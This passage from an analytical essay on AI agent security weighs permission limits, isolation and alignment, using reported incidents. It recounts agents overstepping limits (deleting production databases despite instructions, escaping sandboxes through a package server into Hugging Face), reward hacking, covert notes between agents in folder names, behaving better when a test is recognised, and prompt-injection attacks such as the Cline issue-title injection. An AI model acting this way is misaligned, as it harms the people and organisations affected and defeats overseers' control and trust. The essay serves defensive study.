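History-based rules also block harmless actions. Brewer and Nash's rule lets a user write to one company's file only if the user cannot read unsanitised data about any other company. An analyst who has read both the bank's file and the oil company's may therefore write to neither. Similarly, under the *ClawLess* rule, once the checkout agent had read a file containing a password, it could no longer contact the cloud provider to restart the service, even with a message that had nothing to do with the password. A finer rule would require checking whether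 the password influenced the message, which brings back the unsolved problem of tracking information through a model.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much risk exposure falls when an agent's permissions are limited before it starts work. The test used 600 tasks at a fictional company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission, weighted by risk. Fixed limits for each department removed 27.9 percent of the weighted exposure of an agent that holds all 15 permissions. Adding a small model that read each task description and predicted the permissions it needed raised this to 84.4 percent. However, about 21 percent of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, which exceeds the 10 percent limit Noyan had set for practical use.

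Most of the exposure therefore came from permissions that were irrelevant to the task, which could be removed without watching the agent. When the predicting model was unavailable, banning dangerous combinations of permissions in advance removed only 11.5 to 13.6 percent of the exposure in three departments and blocked 6 to 31 percent of their legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that these bans should apply during the run, when the agent tries to combine the permissions, but did not measure how well that works.

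## The view that safety must come mainly from the model

The first two views put the protection outside the model. On a third view, an agent's safety depends mainly on what the model tries to do, so the most useful work is *alignment*, which means training a model to act as its developers and users intend. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against relying on such training, but calls the effort to make models robust the dominant viewpoint in the field.

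OpenAI and Anthropic invest heavily in alignment and also use sandboxes and monitors. The disagreement is therefore about which kind of protection to rely on most.

### What outside controls miss

The best argument for this view is that permissions broad enough for useful work usually also allow some damage. An agent with permission to restart a shop's checkout service can restart it in the middle of the year's biggest sale. The gateway would allow this because both the operation and the target are permitted. The shop could add a rule against restarts at busy hours, but someone would still have to anticipate the other harmful actions that the permissions allow. A model that takes account of why the shop wants the service running could avoid harms that nobody listed.

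Outside controls also make agents less useful. Part of this loss can be measured because Anthropic offers one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. The safeguards include classifiers, which block requests that look like high-risk work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, reports that in the previous versions, Fable 5.1 scored about five points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

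When the classifiers block a request, an older Claude model answers it instead. Every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on this fallback model, paddo reports, so the safeguard apparently gave the attackers an easier target.

The safeguards are becoming less disruptive. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust. These figures are also weak evidence about ordinary access controls, because a classifier can misinterpret a request, while a credential that cannot reach the payment records blocks nothing else. Narrow credentials become burdensome when someone has to predict which ones a task needs, as in Noyan's test.

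Finally, outside controls may not hold against a more capable model. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, agents escaped a test environment partly by exploiting previously unknown flaws. As models get better at finding such flaws, defenders have to find and fix them sooner, but a model that does not try to escape will not exploit the flaws that remain.

People can also remove a boundary by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The models broke into real systems. Without the boundary, preventing the break-ins depended on the models' conduct and the victims' own defences.

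The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and it ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It took no such actions in the other 34 runs, so internet access alone does not explain the harm.

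### How training can reward the wrong conduct

OpenAI traced part of its own agents' misconduct to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a reward in training without doing the task as intended. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden library, copied the answer and earned a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Another agent had to give a post a particular timestamp, but its tools could not set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the timestamp and earned a reward for that too.

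This kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs for the model responsible for most of the incident, so training can create the behaviour as well as remove it. Unwanted probing is hard to distinguish from useful discovery because, as OpenAI notes, developers sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut. The company now plans to discourage misaligned conduct throughout training and to set thresholds for intervening when it appears.

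### Two tests of conduct

After the incident, OpenAI built a test based on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must develop a working exploit for a software flaw. The test measures how readily the model compromises infrastructure outside the exercise. OpenAI ran it with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) of a production service, and also with the lighter, generic prompts it gives research models. In preliminary experiments, the production set-up could reduce the model's propensity to compromise outside infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI attributes this set-up to ChatGPT in one passage of its report and to Codex, its coding agent, in another.

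The result suggests that a model's behavior depends heavily on its instructions as well as its training. But OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so it is unclear from the comparison whether the model behaved better or had fewer opportunities to misbehave.

The rate left after a 100-fold drop also depends on the starting rate. A drop from 50 percent would leave 0.5 percent, and one from 5 percent would leave 0.05 percent. Neither figure would describe ordinary use, because the exercises ask for exploits and some may be impossible. The set has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, which suggests that tasks agents can't solve lead to much of the misconduct. An agent repairing a checkout service should encounter fewer such tasks.

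But it might meet an attacker, and the test measures only what a model does while pursuing its own task. A strict prompt may still fail against an injected instruction, as happened with Quarkslab's medical assistant.

Anthropic's test comes closer to measuring training because it compares different models. The company put them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded whether they used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, did so in 3.3 percent.

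The test is informative because the sandbox is weak. A model that stays inside a strong sandbox may have respected the boundary or merely failed to cross it. But the 3.1 percent applies only where a way out exists. In ordinary use, the rate also depends on how often agents encounter one. That should be rare in a well-built sandbox, but an agent that runs without a sandbox, as OpenClaw does by default, always has an opening. The testers also chose the scenarios, which may not resemble ordinary work.

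A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators looked inside the model for signs of such recognition. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, they linked a concrete choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test, compared with 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audits were separate from the sandbox test, so the 43 percent cannot be used to correct the 3.1 percent, but they are a reason to expect that the model could behave worse outside tests.

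### How often prompt injection succeeds

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called *system cards*, which include how well the models resist prompt injection. The table gives results for several Claude models from 2026. VentureBeat reported the results for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder reported those for the later models. Four rows show results from a test by Gray Swan, a security firm.

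| Model | Where the attack took place | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.8% |
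| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser use | 129 scenarios | 0% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting and failed most of the time in another. A single score for a model is therefore of little use to an operator, who needs to know how the model performs with the tools the agent will have.

The attack success rate also rises with the number of attempts, but more slowly than it would if attempts were independent. In that case, a 17.8 percent chance per attempt would reach 79 percent after eight attempts. The attackers needed about 200, probably because attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. For the same reason, nobody can calculate the success rate against Opus 5 after 200 attempts from its 2.0 percent rate after 15.

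The browser result is very good, but 129 is a small sample. Even if the true success rate were 2.3 percent, a run of 129 failures would happen about one time in twenty. Real attackers can also keep looking for a scenario that works, rather than drawing scenarios at random.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest gains in agent tests were in resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Opus 5.5, reports similar or better results on every prompt-injection evaluation. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested, and was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic ran these agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production.

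### When the model misreads the request

A company that relies mainly on the model lets it decide what is allowed based on how it interprets instructions. If an engineer tells the checkout agent to clear out the old orders, the model must decide which orders are old and whether to archive or delete them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that such instructions depend on context, and that even a model that always gives the same output for the same input can go wrong when an attacker changes the input. Persistent attackers have beaten published model-level defences. If the agent's credential does not allow it to delete orders, it cannot delete them however the model interprets the instruction.

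If an operator narrows the set of actions permitted by rules enforced outside the model, everything that was forbidden before also stays forbidden, as long as enforcement works. Retraining a model offers no such assurance. Opus 5.5 matched or beat its predecessor on prompt injection but did worse than other models at refusing malicious requests.

The paper also answers the argument that a capable model will escape any sandbox. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the controls blocked direct connections but left an indirect route through a shared service. The researchers take this as a failure of complete mediation that a better design could correct, not as evidence that containment must fail. They concede that such a design is hard to build and validate, particularly when it depends on large, general-purpose services. The argument therefore still has some force for any agent that needs those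 services.

### Combining the two, and choosing between them

Good conduct and outside enforcement reduce different parts of the same risk:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{controls fail} \mid \text{attempt})$$

If a model attempts a forbidden action in 1 task out of 100, and outside controls stop 99 of every 100 such attempts, then 1 task in 10,000 ends in harm. Training can make the attempts rarer, and enforcement reduces the fraction that succeed. That fraction also depends on the model, because an agent that keeps trying, or passes what it learns to other agents, is more likely to find a gap in the controls than one that makes a single careless request. Training a model to give up when it meets a boundary therefore helps reduce both the number of attempts and the fraction that succeed.

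Developers' safety plans combine alignment training with other controls. OpenAI wants better alignment training and several independent controls, because it assumes that any one control may fail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies on both, but more on the model in the worst case. It rates severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

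Most designs can combine safety training with runtime enforcement. The checkout agent, for example, can run on a well-trained model and use a credential that cannot reach the payment records. But when evaluators switch off a model's safeguards to measure its capabilities, they give up some of its restraint and have to rely on enforcement.

Operators face a harder choice when a task needs a permission that the agent could also use to cause serious damage, and nobody can write a rule that separates the two uses. They can grant the permission and rely on the model, or withhold it and leave that step to a person. If an agent performs 1,000 tasks a day and misuses its access in 0.1 percent of them, the operator should expect about one misuse a day. A team that can reverse a bad configuration change in minutes might accept that rate, but a power grid operator could not accept it for an agent that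 opens circuit breakers. None of the test results above could show that the true rate would be low enough for the grid.

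## Do the incidents show old failures or new ones?

Incidents in which deployed agents caused damage are another way to compare the first two views. If established security engineering is enough, each incident should involve a missing control that engineers already knew how to build and that would have prevented the harm. If agents need their own runtime assurance, some of the harm should have happened despite ordinary controls, or because nobody could build the control that was needed.

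### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, some Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers in mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, which shows what they spend on cloud services. The Standard, relaying a Financial Times report, put the interruption at 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, an AWS AI tool, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, although they normally would have.

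Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, "not AI", and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts, but the company told the Financial Times that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

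The two accounts mostly agree on the events, but the newspaper describes what the agent did with its access, while Amazon explains why it had that access. Narrower roles and second reviewers both existed in December 2025, so this incident fits the established view. But Amazon's comparison with other tools shows only that the role permitted the deletion. An engineer with the same role might almost never delete a whole environment to make a change. The Decoder reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. That lack of evidence doesn't show that mistakes are equally common with and without AI tools.

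A dispute over later outages at Amazon's retail business was harder to resolve. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note whose list of contributing factors included new uses of generative AI with safeguards "not yet fully established". According to Fortune (2026), someone removed a reference to AI-assisted changes from an internal document before the meeting for which it was written. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that an engineer in that incident followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Tighter permissions for the agent would not have helped in that case, because the engineer made the change.

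### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. In April 2026 its founder, Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says the agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it could also delete production data. A single request deleted the live database and, as far as Crane could see, every recent backup.

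Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data, which Crane confirmed in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane says every Railway token is all-powerful. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could limit a token to one project or environment, but the company did not make this choice obvious. A token limited to staging could not have touched the live database. However, a token for managing the domains of live services has to work in production, and Abdelwahab describes permissions by type of action only for a login system for outside apps. Railway therefore let customers limit a token to one environment, but may not have let them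 limit it to managing domains, as this token required.

The other missing control, a delay before deletion, is simpler. Railway's dashboard held each deletion for 48 hours so that the customer could undo it, but deletions requested directly through Railway's API took effect immediately. Railway added the delay to the API within days.

PocketOS had also told the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked, but nothing outside the model enforced this. An agent at the coding platform Replit had broken a similarly unenforced instruction in July 2025, when it wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a declared freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). Both agents wrote contrite explanations when their users asked, but these are weak evidence of what caused the deletions, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without a reliable record of how it chose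 an action.

Permission limits and a delay would have prevented the lasting damage at PocketOS, and engineers have long known how to build both. The new danger, which NIST warns of, is that an agent will pick up a forgotten credential to widen its access. A script that manages domains would have used the token only for domains. Abdelwahab says Railway designed its interface for callers such as deployment scripts, whereas an agent acts on its interpretation of a task, and that interpretation can drift.

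### Cline's issue sorter

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers set up a second agent, based on Claude, to sort GitHub *issues*, the bug reports and requests that people file. This agent could run shell commands and edit files, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. The issue's title went straight into the prompt. adnanthekhan's *Clinejection* describes tests on a copy of the repository in which a malicious title made the agent run an outsider's code every time.

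The maintainers had correctly restricted the agent's GitHub token so that it could not publish a release. But the agent's workflow shared a store of temporary build files with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could get around this restriction by tampering with those files to take over the nightly job and steal its publishing credentials, which also worked for ordinary releases.

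The researcher reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, tried three more times to reach the company, and published it on February 9. Cline removed the agent that day and replaced its credentials, but deleted the wrong publishing token, so the exposed one still worked. On February 17 someone used it to release a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* describes OpenClaw as unrelated and non-malicious, and reports no other changes to Cline's files, so the attack did far less harm than it could have.

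The security firm StepSecurity put the number of downloads at roughly 4,000 over the eight hours (The Hacker News, 2026). One machine can download a package several times, and some downloads never lead to an installation, so the attack may have put OpenClaw on fewer than the 4,000 machines people sometimes cite. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. It is also unproven that the thief got in through the issue sorter. adnanthekhan calls it the most obvious path and found signs that someone had tampered with the build files from January 31, but could not confirm how.

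Cline could have prevented the attack with controls that existed in December. It could have limited the agent that sorted bug reports to reading files and posting comments, kept release jobs away from shared build files, used a separate publishing identity for test versions, and answered its security mail. adnanthekhan agrees that "the individual components of this attack are not new" and sees the danger in how they combine. Outsiders used to need a code contribution or a maintainer's stolen account to reach a build pipeline like this one, but the agent made it possible with the title of a bug report.

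### One attacker, several build pipelines

Between February 21 and March 2, 2026, an account named hackerbot-claw searched public GitHub repositories for build workflows it could exploit. It described itself as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) lists seven targets. Sharma writes for StepSecurity, which sells a defence against such attacks, but one victim has published its own account. The campaign is especially useful evidence because the same attacker met different defences within a few days.

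That victim was the monitoring company Datadog. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that the company's AI reviewer flagged the first malicious pull request within a minute. The attacker sent another, and its code ran because the workflow inserted file names chosen by an outsider into a shell script, a well-known mistake that has nothing to do with language models. The attacker could then add a harmless commit on a new branch, but company-wide rules kept it from changing the main branch or the release tags, and it could not reach any critical secrets.

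At Trivy, a widely used security scanner, one workflow ran outsiders' code with access to the repository's secrets. An attacker stole a powerful token and, according to Sharma, used it to make the repository private, delete years of releases and push a suspicious file to a marketplace for editor extensions.

The attacker ran code in both pipelines, and the outcome depended on what that code could reach. The two repositories differed in other ways, so the comparison is not controlled, but it is good evidence that ordinary permission limits can contain an attack after the first defence fails. The break-ins also show what an agent can do as an attacker. They provide little evidence about the risks of deploying one, because neither victim had an agent in the workflow that failed.

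The campaign did target defenders' agents elsewhere, trying prompt injection twice on an agent that sorts issues for another Datadog repository and twice on an AI code reviewer for the ambient-code project. Claude refused all four times. Both projects had also restricted what the agent could do, so a successful injection would have gained the attacker little. Hamsen and colleagues do not advise relying on refusals, and cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7 percent chance of a successful injection against Opus 4.6.

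### The support worker who wasn't there

Meta's support assistant is the clearest case of an agent taking over a decision that a person used to make, though it is not a critical system in the sense used here. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, Meta introduced it in March 2026 to "resolve account issues from start to finish", including password resets. Attackers asked it to send reset links for other people's Instagram accounts to their own email addresses, and it did. This worked on accounts without two-factor authentication. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. The breach began on April 17, and Meta discovered it on May 31.

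Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argues that a human support worker would have stopped the attack by noticing that a stranger wanted to redirect a celebrity's recovery email. On this account, organisations never wrote many of their authorisation rules into software because they relied on the judgement of whoever handled the request. An agent in that job carries out any operation it is permitted to perform, so the unwritten rules are no longer applied, even though nobody decided to remove them.

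This argument identifies a real risk, but Meta's own explanation doesn't fit it well. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, quotes a breach notice in which the company says the assistant "functioned as intended". Meta's explanation is that, because of a bug elsewhere in the system, nothing properly checked whether the email address belonged to the account. If so, software was supposed to enforce the rule and failed to. Human support workers also fall for convincing stories, so a person would probably have stopped only some of the requests, but might have noticed the pattern much sooner than six weeks into it.

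Stack Overflow calls the failure "an ordinary engineering gap" and recommends an ordinary fix, checking that the logged-in user owns the account before changing its recovery address. Quarkslab made the same fix to its medical assistant. The hard part for a company is finding every such check that its staff perform without a written rule. Once someone writes these checks down as rules, established security engineering can enforce them.

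### Eleven attacks sorted by principle

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* tests five established principles on a larger set of cases, eleven attacks on commercial agents, and marks in a table which principles each attack violated. The *tamper resistance* principle extends Anderson's demand for a tamper-proof monitor to the whole trusted computing base. The *human weak link* principle requires designs to account for mistakes by users, administrators and developers. The table leaves out secure information flow because all eleven attacks violated it.

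| Attack | What happened | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Hidden text in a message made it put private data into a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | It opened its own files to the internet | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT memory | A planted instruction kept leaking later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | It rewrote its own settings to allow new commands | Tamper resistance |
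| DeepSeek | Its output ran as code in the victim's browser | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | Its output contained control codes that the terminal obeyed | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | It copied personal data into an attacker's web page | Human weak link |
| Devin, secrets | It sent stored secrets to an outside server | Least privilege |
| Cursor | A planted ticket led it to leak credentials | Least privilege |
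| Claude Code | It leaked secrets through a command that needed no approval | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | A web page persuaded it to run a command | Least privilege, human weak link |

The table lists information flow for all eleven attacks, least privilege for six, complete mediation for three, and the other two principles for two each. The paper's descriptions of the attacks differ slightly from the table, though not on information flow. They add least privilege to the ChatGPT memory attack, which would raise its count to seven, and add complete mediation and tamper resistance to the Cursor attack. They also leave out the human weak link, which the table lists for Operator.

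Even when we can name the principle an attack violated, an existing tool might not have stopped it. Existing tools clearly would have stopped some of the eleven attacks. Amp's developers could have made the settings file read-only for the agent, and Claude Code's could have required approval for the command that leaked the secrets. In other cases, the paper says the tool is missing. Asking the user to confirm every page that Operator visits would be impractical, and the paper calls the better alternatives, sandboxing and information flow control for models, an open problem. Devin falls in between, because a fixed list of permitted ports would have helped, but the right list may depend on the task.

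The principle with the most violations is therefore one that existing tools cannot yet enforce precisely inside a language model. The result of eleven out of eleven supports the second view at least as well as it supports established security engineering, because it shows how often agents need a tool that does not exist.

The count also depends on how broadly an information-flow violation is defined. Nearly any successful prompt injection qualifies, because it either lets untrusted text steer the agent or sends private data to the wrong place. A collection of prompt injections will therefore score close to 100 percent whatever else went wrong. A fairer test would fix the policy in advance, run both the attacks and a set of legitimate tasks against it, and count how many of each it blocked. Pirch and colleagues did the first half of this with their 16 attacks.

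The eleven incidents are also not a random sample, although the paper calls them representative. They are demonstrations by security researchers, and ten come from one blog, Embrace the Red, which the paper also lists as an affiliation. Christodorescu and colleagues used the same eleven in 2025. All of them involve an attacker, whereas the deletions at AWS, PocketOS and Replit happened without one.

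### What public incidents leave out

In every deployed case above, someone can point to a known control that was missing or broken. This favours the established view, but less than it seems to, because people who investigate an accident usually find some control that would have prevented it. Companies also have reasons to prefer one explanation over another. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blames permissions, while StepSecurity, which sells protection for build pipelines, warns of agents attacking other agents.

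The way incidents become public distorts the sample too. The Kiro interruption came out because employees talked to a newspaper, the PocketOS deletion because an angry founder posted about it, and Meta's incident because the company had to file a notice with Maine. Datadog published an account of attacks it contained, but companies seldom do this, so the record probably understates how often ordinary controls work. The record also misses damage that nobody noticed, such as a subtle fault in merged code, which ordinary controls may be worst at preventing.

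Incidents that involve AI attract more attention than similar ones that do not. The Financial Times noted that a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 was far more severe than either of the two outages it linked to AI tools. Amazon blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Datadog's *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) discusses three prominent attacks on build pipelines and describes only one, hackerbot-claw, as AI-powered. A list of AI incidents cannot show whether agents cause more harm than the people and scripts they replace.

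Public databases can also omit the most important details. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the incident to the agent misinterpreting a routine task, and doesn't mention the token or the missing delay. It also reports significant data loss, although Railway recovered the data. A researcher who counted causes from such summaries would find many agent errors and few missing controls.

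Better evidence would start with rates of harm. A cloud provider could report how many production changes agents, people and scripts each made, and how many of those changes caused an outage or lost data, comparing similar tasks done with similar permissions. If people cause harm in 1 change out of 10,000 and agents in 2, a provider would need about 235,000 changes from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A large cloud provider could collect that many, unlike PocketOS.

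Incident rates would show whether agents are more dangerous, but not whether existing controls are enough. To judge the controls, each incident report would have to list which ones were on, whether they worked, and what they had blocked before the harm occurred. The informative incidents are those in which an agent did serious damage even though its permissions were as narrow as the task allowed, a second person had reviewed the change, and the operator could undo mistakes. If such incidents stay rare over millions of agent actions under those conditions, established security engineering is enough. If they are common and mostly happen in tasks that need broad permissions, operators need controls beyond established security engineering.

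## Can isolation hold a capable agent?

Isolation limits the damage an agent can do even when its permissions are too broad or its model behaves badly. The operator gives the agent an environment that contains only what it needs, then defends the boundary. This is one of the oldest methods in security engineering, and the view that existing methods are enough depends heavily on it. But in 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

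### What an operator has to trust

Suppose the shop's checkout agent has to build and test a fix before proposing it. It needs a shell, a compiler and some outside software packages. The shop can confine this work in several ways, often in combination.

A *process sandbox* is a set of restrictions that the operating system's kernel places on one program, such as which folders it may write to. It adds little overhead, and coding tools on laptops often use one. The shop has to trust the kernel, whoever wrote the restrictions, and every program outside the sandbox that later opens a file the agent wrote.

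A *container* gives a group of programs their own view of the file system, the network and running programs. All the containers on a machine still share its kernel, and the programs inside can make several hundred kinds of request to it. A flaw in how the kernel handles any of these may let the agent out. Isolation also depends on the container's settings, because a container with enough privileges barely isolates anything.

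A *user-space kernel* puts another layer between the agent and the host kernel. Google's gVisor is an ordinary program that handles most of the agent's requests itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host kernel. The shop has to trust gVisor and the part of the host kernel that gVisor uses.

A *virtual machine* (VM) runs a complete guest operating system with its own kernel, and the processor keeps its memory apart from the host's. Software on the host imitates the hardware the guest expects, such as a disk and a network card. On Linux, a part of the kernel called KVM usually shares this work with a separate program such as QEMU, which can imitate many devices. A *micro virtual machine*, such as one run by Amazon's Firecracker, gives the guest only a few simple devices, so there is less code to attack. The shop still has to trust the processor, KVM and Firecracker.

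*Network egress control* limits where traffic from the sandbox can go. If a firewall allows connections only to a package server, the operator has to trust the firewall, the package server, and everything that server can reach. A stronger VM doesn't remove this risk, because it protects the host from the agent, and an agent can attack an outside company over a permitted connection without leaving its VM.

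### How a package server undid OpenAI's boundary

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exploit-writing exercises. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Both ran without OpenAI's production safeguards, which cut attacks on outside infrastructure more than 100-fold in the company's later test.

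To isolate the agents, OpenAI gave each run its own container and used separate controls to keep the containers from contacting the internet directly. Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial package server that fetched packages from public registries for them.

The package server therefore had connections on both sides of the boundary. An agent that could choose which address the server fetched had a way out, however strong its container was. Many runs also used the same credentials for the server, so agents in unrelated runs could leave files for one another without exploiting any flaw. In May, they began to use such files as notes.

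| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left notes on the package server, then used it to reach the internet | A team saw some of this around May 26 |
| June 26 | Gained administrator control of the server | Reported no response that day |
| June 27 | Probed the internal network | Received an alert, traced it to the tests and let them continue |
| July 4–5 | Used the server so heavily that it failed | Received an alert, took the server offline and rebuilt it |
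| July 8 | Reached the internet through the rebuilt server | Had resumed cyber tests the day before |
| July 11–13 | Ran code on Hugging Face's production systems | Did not notice |
| July 19 | Took control of a cluster inside OpenAI | Received an alert and stopped the tests |

The rebuild removed the shared credentials from new runs and blocked the vulnerable functions that OpenAI knew about. But the server could still reach the internet, and agents got out through it again within about a day of the tests resuming. They also found a new way to leave notes, by writing them in folder names. In a review summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned channel between July 7 and 13.

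On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One then tried to connect to the internet directly, but the network controls blocked it, and it reached the internet through the package server instead. Other agents had already done the same on July 8, so a stronger VM alone would not have prevented the incident.

### What the agents reached

Once online, the agents guessed that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to their test. They found credentials that its users had exposed publicly and combined them with flaws in how the platform processed datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production workers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in less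 than 13 hours.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, using a system that sorts security alerts with language models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. Its responders then tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The responders switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. They did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the day after the disclosure, as a customer worried about its own data, and did not connect its agents to the intrusion until July 20.

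*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. The harm was small compared with the access the agents had, largely because they were looking only for the answers to a test.

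### The principles and the missed alerts

Besides breaking complete mediation, the package server violated least privilege, because agents only needed to read packages but could also write files and make the server contact outside addresses. Under a third principle from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *least common mechanism*, users who should be kept apart should share as little machinery as possible, but unrelated runs shared both the server and its credentials.

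A read-only server with a fixed set of packages and no internet connection would have closed the route, and engineers already knew how to build one. This supports the view that established security engineering is enough. OpenAI says that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", though it thinks they greatly increase what an attacker can do.

But the agents also found several previously unknown flaws in a commercial product and worked on the problem in parallel for weeks. A design with one weak service might have survived years of ordinary use, but operators can no longer count on that when the users are agents that look for flaws.

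The monitoring worked better than the response. OpenAI had two clear warnings before any agent ran code at Hugging Face, the first of them two weeks ahead. On June 27, responders linked the network probing to ExploitGym and to the notes on the package server, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the server, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the notes or understand their significance.

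OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this environment and requires risky code to run in VM-based sandboxes, with separate network controls for the sandbox and the cluster. Staff who receive a serious alert about a model's conduct must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company says its new monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It made this claim in hindsight, and an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, which nobody did with the June alert.

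### Boundaries that nobody had to break

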